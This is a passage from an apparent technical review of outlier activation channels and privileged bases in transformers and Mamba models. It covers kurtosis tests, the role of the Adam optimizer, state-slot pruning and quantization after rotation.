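| Effect of setting to zero | BERT-base loss 2.30 to 4.53 | LLaMA2-7B perplexity 5.47 to infinite | Mamba-130m LAMBADA accuracy 44% to 0% | not reported |
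| Same test on random or ordinary values | almost no effect | no effect | not reported | not reported |
| Effect of setting to the mean | not reported | none | not reported | not reported |
| Link to sink tokens | not reported | yes, at the same tokens | not reported | not reported |

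## Testing whether the outliers show a privileged basis

Discussions of outlier channels often run three claims together:

1. Some channels hold much larger values than the others.
2. The architecture or the training favours the channel axes over other directions.
3. Single channels carry a meaning that a person could read.

Large channels can appear even when nothing favours the axes. Suppose every token's vector in a 2,560-channel residual stream points along the same random direction. Its largest coordinate is then typically about 3.5 times the root mean square. If the root mean square is 3, the cutoff of 6 from *LLM.int8()* flags more than 100 channels, and they stay large at every token. A random rotation of the axes would typically give about as many. But a random direction in so many dimensions practically never produces a channel at 30 times the root mean square. Outliers that extreme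 are good evidence that something favours the axes, but they don't identify the cause.

A privileged basis doesn't make individual channels interpretable. Massive activations in transformers occupy fixed channels and keep almost the same value whatever the text, so they carry little information about it. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, suspect that steady outlier channels are also by-products of training and match no feature of the text. Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, mention early evidence that learned features do align with outlier channels, but give no data.

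In Mamba's inner channels, SiLU, the gate and Mamba-1's separate decays for each channel favour the coordinate axes. Outliers in the residual stream are harder to explain. Pierro and Abreu found them in mostly the same channels from layer to layer, although RMSNorm's learned scales are the only part of the architecture that favours particular axes there. The same question arises for the residual stream in transformers, where researchers have tested it directly.

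### The kurtosis test on a transformer

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a 200-million-parameter transformer with 1,280 channels. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 channels had a value above 6 at least once in a batch of 128 texts of 1,024 tokens.

One test for a privileged basis is to treat the coordinates of one token's vector as samples from a distribution, compute their kurtosis, and average it over many tokens. If nothing favours the axes, each feature should point in a random direction. The coordinates of a random direction are, up to a common scale, independent Gaussian draws, and a sum of such vectors is Gaussian too, so the kurtosis should be 3. A much higher kurtosis means that large values line up with the axes. A kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule out a privileged basis, because features that lie on the axes and have Gaussian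 values also give 3.

The test is very sensitive. A vector with one channel at 100 and 2,559 channels of standard Gaussian noise has a kurtosis of about 1,600, and a random rotation brings it down to about 3. Elhage and colleagues saw the same pattern in their model, with heavy tails in the original coordinates and a kurtosis almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

They then tested whether LayerNorm was the cause, because it depends on the axes by subtracting the mean of the coordinates and scaling each channel separately. They replaced it with a version that divides by the root mean square and has one learned scale for the whole vector. The tails were at least as heavy as before.

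Limited numerical precision was another suspected cause of the privileged basis. Floating-point sums lose accuracy when they mix large and small numbers, and a model might avoid this by putting them in separate coordinates. Elhage and colleagues tested this by rotating every weight matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream of a trained model. The loss rose by much less than it varies between random seeds.

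Next they trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. One model used the same rotation at every read and write, and the other used a different one for each. Both learned as well as the ordinary model, and both had a residual-stream kurtosis of almost exactly 3. With a single rotation, the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates the layers computed in, while only small tails remained there with separate rotations. The outliers therefore seem to grow when many layers work in the same coordinates.

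That left the Adam optimizer as the strongest remaining operation that depends on the axes. Elhage and colleagues call this conclusion provisional because they never changed the optimizer.

### How Adam can favour an axis

Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, every weight with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by about the learning rate $\eta$.

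Suppose two weights have gradient (3, 0.1). Plain gradient descent moves them directly against the gradient, even if we rotate the coordinates. Adam's first step is $(-\eta, -\eta)$. If we first rotate the weight vector clockwise by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (2.19, −2.05) and Adam's step is $(-\eta, \eta)$. Rotating back gives about $(-1.41\eta, 0)$, a different step from the same gradient. Reordering the weights or flipping their signs has no such effect.

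*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) confirms this on a small matrix-fitting problem. A general rotation changed the matrix that Adam found by about a third of its size, while reordering and sign flips changed it only by floating-point error. Gradient descent gave the same answer in all cases.

This shows that Adam treats the axes differently, but not that it produces outliers on them. Changing the optimizer tests that more directly.

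### Training transformers with other optimizers

Caples and Neuhaus trained a 12-million-parameter transformer on simple children's stories, once using Adam and once using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. The SGD run needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

Kaul and colleagues compared more optimizers on a 130-million-parameter GPT-2. Their own optimizer, OrthoAdam, rotates the gradient by a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's step in the new coordinates and rotates the step back. They also changed the softmax so that attention weights can sum to less than 1, which lets a head attend to nothing.

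| Optimizer | Learned scales in the normalization | Attention weights | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | one per channel | may sum to less than 1 | 230.4 | 26.6 |
| Adam | one for the whole vector | may sum to less than 1 | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times the steps | one for the whole vector | may sum to less than 1 | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, 8 times the steps | one for the whole vector | may sum to less than 1 | 3.2 | 33.4 |
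| OrthoAdam | one for the whole vector | may sum to less than 1 | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | one per channel | may sum to less than 1 | 380.9 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam | one for the whole vector | must sum to 1 | 323.0 | 27.3 |

OrthoAdam removed the outliers with almost no increase in perplexity, but only when combined with the other two changes. OrthoAdam with a scale for each channel, or with the ordinary softmax, gave higher kurtosis than Adam in the second row. The optimizer is therefore an important cause of the outliers in these models, but not the only one.

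In longer training runs, Kaul and colleagues measured the first token separately. In GPT-2, OrthoAdam alone lowered the kurtosis at later tokens from 141.5 to 20.2, but at the first token only from 514.9 to 446.4. Changing only the softmax lowered the kurtosis at the first token to 175.4 and left the kurtosis at later tokens at 144.2. These results fit the distinction between steady outlier channels and massive activations. The results for a Llama-style model of the same size fit it less well, since OrthoAdam alone changed neither kurtosis figure and only the two changes together removed the outliers.

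Mamba has no softmax, which removes one source of outliers. But its RMSNorm has a learned scale for each channel, and such a scale was enough to bring outliers back in training with OrthoAdam.

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, obtained a similar result with SOAP, an optimizer that runs AdamW in coordinates computed from the gradients and updated during training. Their kurtosis measure first averages each channel over tokens, so it is 1 when all channels are equally large. In a 125-million-parameter transformer, replacing AdamW with SOAP lowered the kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1. After rounding to 8 bits, the AdamW model had a perplexity of 59.0 and the SOAP model 16.4. Removing the normalization layers, with changes to keep training stable, also lowered the kurtosis, to 12.0 with AdamW and 1.2 with SOAP.

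### Strong directions in the data

Outliers could also come from the data, if all tokens share a strong common direction. He and colleagues derive an identity that links the two. Take $n$ tokens and $d$ channels, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. Let $G_{ij}$ be the sum over tokens of channel $i$ times channel $j$, and $S_{ab}$ the dot product of the vectors of tokens $a$ and $b$. Writing $\kappa$ for their kurtosis,

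$$n^2 d\,\kappa + \sum_{i \neq j} G_{ij}^2 = \sum_{a,b} S_{ab}^2.$$

When the tokens resemble one another, the right side is large, so either the kurtosis or the products between channels must be large. If all tokens have the same vector, the right side is $n^2d^2$. If that vector lies along one axis, $\kappa = d$ and the products between channels are zero. If its entries are all equal, $\kappa = 1$ and the products account for the rest of the total. A strong common direction therefore allows an outlier channel but doesn't have to lie along an axis.

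In He and colleagues' 1.2-billion-parameter transformer, the layer with the worst outliers (kurtosis above 1,000) also had the most similar tokens (average similarity above 0.8). They also found that this link between outliers and token similarity depends on whether the optimizer scales each weight separately. One possible explanation for all of these results is that a direction shared across tokens makes the activations large and the optimizer turns that direction towards an axis, but none of these experiments tests the two steps separately.

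### Four tests for Mamba

The tests apply to Mamba with some changes, but the Mamba studies discussed so far have published results for only parts of these tests.

The kurtosis test works best on the residual stream. If the kurtosis is far above 3 and falls to 3 after a random rotation, the channel basis is privileged. If it is near 3 before the rotation, the largest channels are no larger than would be expected along random directions. The measurement should come before RMSNorm, because its learned scales favour the axes by themselves.

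A kurtosis of 3, the Gaussian value, is the wrong baseline for the inner channels. SiLU sends about half of its inputs close to zero, so large Gaussian inputs come out with a kurtosis of about 5.4 even if no channel is an outlier. Multiplying an independent Gaussian scan output by the SiLU gate gives about 18. Only values well above these baselines would point to outlier channels, and if a rotation brought the kurtosis down to 3, that would confirm only that elementwise operations favour the axes. The closest published result for Mamba is from Xu and colleagues, whose Hadamard rotation lowered the rounding error of the gate projection's input by about a third.

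Removing channels tests whether the model depends on them. Let $p$ be the part of a vector $v$ that lies in the outlier channels. The experimenter compares the loss from using $v - p$ with the loss from adding to $v$ a random vector of the same length as $p$. If removing $p$ raises the loss much more, the model relies on that component. If both raise the loss by similar amounts, the model may just be sensitive to changes of that size.

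RMSNorm complicates this comparison because deleting a large channel before the norm rescales all the others. If one channel has value 100 and the other 1,023 have value 1, deleting the large channel makes the normalized values of the others 3.3 times larger. To avoid this, the experimenter should keep the original divisor or intervene after the norm.

Even a clear result wouldn't show that the axis itself is special, since any direction the model uses would behave the same way. Measuring the cosine between the outlier axis and the leading principal direction of the data would help. In 2,560 dimensions, the cosine between a fixed axis and a random direction is typically about 0.02, so a cosine near 1 would mean that the strongest direction is closely aligned with a channel.

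Pierro and Abreu removed Mamba's outlier channels but did not compare this with removing randomly chosen channels. Sunku Mohan and colleagues multiplied selected coordinates of Mamba's hidden states by 2 or 5, and reported an average gain of 8.27% over seven state-space models and six benchmarks. In Mamba-130M they selected 668 of 768 coordinates. Scaling that many coordinates is close to scaling the whole vector, which treats every axis the same, so the gain is weak evidence about individual channels.

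Comparing Mamba-1 with Mamba-2 would separate the effect of the decays from other causes of alignment with the axes. Within a Mamba-2 head, the recurrence treats all directions alike, so any alignment in the scan output must come from the scan input or the skip term. In Mamba-1, the recurrence can also add alignment. The researcher would measure kurtosis over groups of 64 channels before and after the scan, in the original and in rotated coordinates. A larger rise in Mamba-1 than in Mamba-2 would suggest that the decays contribute to the alignment.

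Published checkpoints differ in too many other ways for a clean comparison of per-channel and per-head decay. Rochau's HybridMamba is a better starting point because its code reproduces the scans of Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and the standard Mamba-3 as special cases. A researcher could use it to train two models that differ only in whether each channel or each head has its own decay, then compare their outliers. Rochau compares the designs on loss and recall, not outliers.

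The training test would replace AdamW with OrthoAdam, SOAP or SGD and give each RMSNorm a single scale. If the residual stream's kurtosis falls to about 3 while the loss stays the same, the optimizer is a main cause of the privileged basis in the residual stream. If the kurtosis stays high, Mamba has a source that the transformer experiments didn't reveal. In either case, the inner channels should stay somewhat aligned with the basis because SiLU and the gate remain.

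### Pruning state slots and pruning rotated directions

The state dimension allows a further test, because one can shrink the memory by deleting either individual slots or directions that mix them. If Mamba-2 used the slots as its units, deleting the least useful ones should work about as well as any other deletion of the same size.

*GHOST* (Menezes and Kyrillidis, 2026) runs sample text through the model and scores each slot by its squared contents times the squared strength with which the model reads it. It deletes the lowest-scoring slots in one layer, then reruns the text before scoring the next. Halving the state of the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 this way raised its WikiText-2 perplexity from 13.17 to 14.23. Random deletion raised it to 17.77, and deleting the slots with small weights raised it to 29.34. Across the model's 6,144 slots, weight size did not correlate positively with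 slot activity. Searching the weights for outliers, as Kovaleva and colleagues did in BERT, could therefore miss the most active slots.

Shang and colleagues compress the state by deleting rotated directions. They reran GHOST and added a control that keeps the best original slots by almost the same score, calculated for all layers at once from their own calibration text. The table gives WikiText-2 perplexity at equal state size.

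| Model | All 128 slots | GHOST, 64 slots | Best 64 slots | Best 64 directions | GHOST, 32 slots | Best 32 slots | Best 32 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130M | 25.21 | 28.35 | 28.30 | 27.02 | 38.67 | 37.11 | 31.61 |
| 370M | 17.97 | 19.69 | 19.54 | 19.00 | 459.6 | 62.65 | 21.62 |
| 780M | 14.78 | 16.17 | 15.96 | 15.04 | 101.2 | 43.91 | 16.11 |
| 1.3B | 12.39 | 13.47 | 13.49 | 13.01 | 22.75 | 19.78 | 15.20 |
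| 2.7B | 10.93 | 11.65 | 11.48 | 11.08 | 14.56 | 13.71 | 11.65 |

Directions did better than slots in every model at both sizes. At half size, the average increase in perplexity was 1.5 for the best slots and 0.8 for the best directions. Shang and colleagues' full method also gives more directions to the layers that need them, which lowers the increase to 0.3. GHOST's average increase was 1.6, so roughly two thirds of the full method's advantage over GHOST comes from the change of basis and the rest from how it distributes directions across layers.

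The change of basis hardly helped with recall of a five-digit number hidden in a 512-token text. At half size, GHOST lost 27.5 points of accuracy on average and the rotated directions lost 25.8. Distributing the directions unevenly across layers reduced the loss to 2.9 points.

GHOST's failures at quarter size should be interpreted with some caution. Deleting 70% of the slots in the 1.3-billion-parameter model raised perplexity by 23% in Menezes and Kyrillidis's own tests, while deleting 75% raised it by 84% in Shang and colleagues' rerun. The rerun used shorter calibration texts and scored perplexity differently, which may explain part of the difference. At half size, the rerun came close to the original result.

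The slots aren't entirely arbitrary, though. Shang and colleagues found that the 64 best-placed slots could capture 69% to 72% of their best 64-direction subspace, compared with 55% of a random subspace and 100% of one made of whole slots. Something seems to align the useful directions partly with the slots, possibly the SiLU that Mamba-2 applies to $B$ and $C$, or Adam.

Random deletions support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Keeping 64 random slots raised perplexity by 56%, 57% and 77% in the three smallest models, while keeping 64 random rotated directions raised it by 79%, 135% and over 100,000%. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, keeping slots raised it more, by 48% compared with 31% for directions.

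It is also unclear whether the rotated directions have meanings of their own. In most heads, one direction holds about 90% of the state's energy, and Shang and colleagues describe it as a bias because it follows the average of what the model writes. Calibrating on different text could turn individual axes among the weaker directions by up to 90 degrees with little change in perplexity, so someone trying to interpret one of these axes might find a different direction after the next calibration run.

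### What quantization by rotation can show

If a Hadamard transform restores a quantized model's accuracy, the original axes were evidently a poor choice for a grid with one step size. This doesn't show why, because an optimizer, an elementwise function and a chance alignment can all produce the same large values.

Successful quantization after a rotation doesn't show that the model makes no use of its channels, because the inverse rotation restores every one of them. Quamba's transform succeeds on the gated vector, where the architecture plainly favours the axes, and QuaRot's succeeds on a transformer's residual stream, where it mostly doesn't, so success can't distinguish between the two cases. Failure is equally ambiguous, since correlated channels can make a plain Hadamard transform fail even if nothing favours the axes.

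Training without the outliers is a more informative test. Kaul and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter GPT-2 with Adam and the ordinary softmax, and rounding its weights to 4 bits raised its perplexity from 13.4 to 3,578. When they trained it with OrthoAdam and the modified softmax instead, the same rounding raised perplexity from 13.3 to 13.6, with no rotation. If outliers have the same causes in Mamba, a Mamba model trained this way should gain little from a Hadamard rotation of its residual stream, but it should still gain from one before the output projection.
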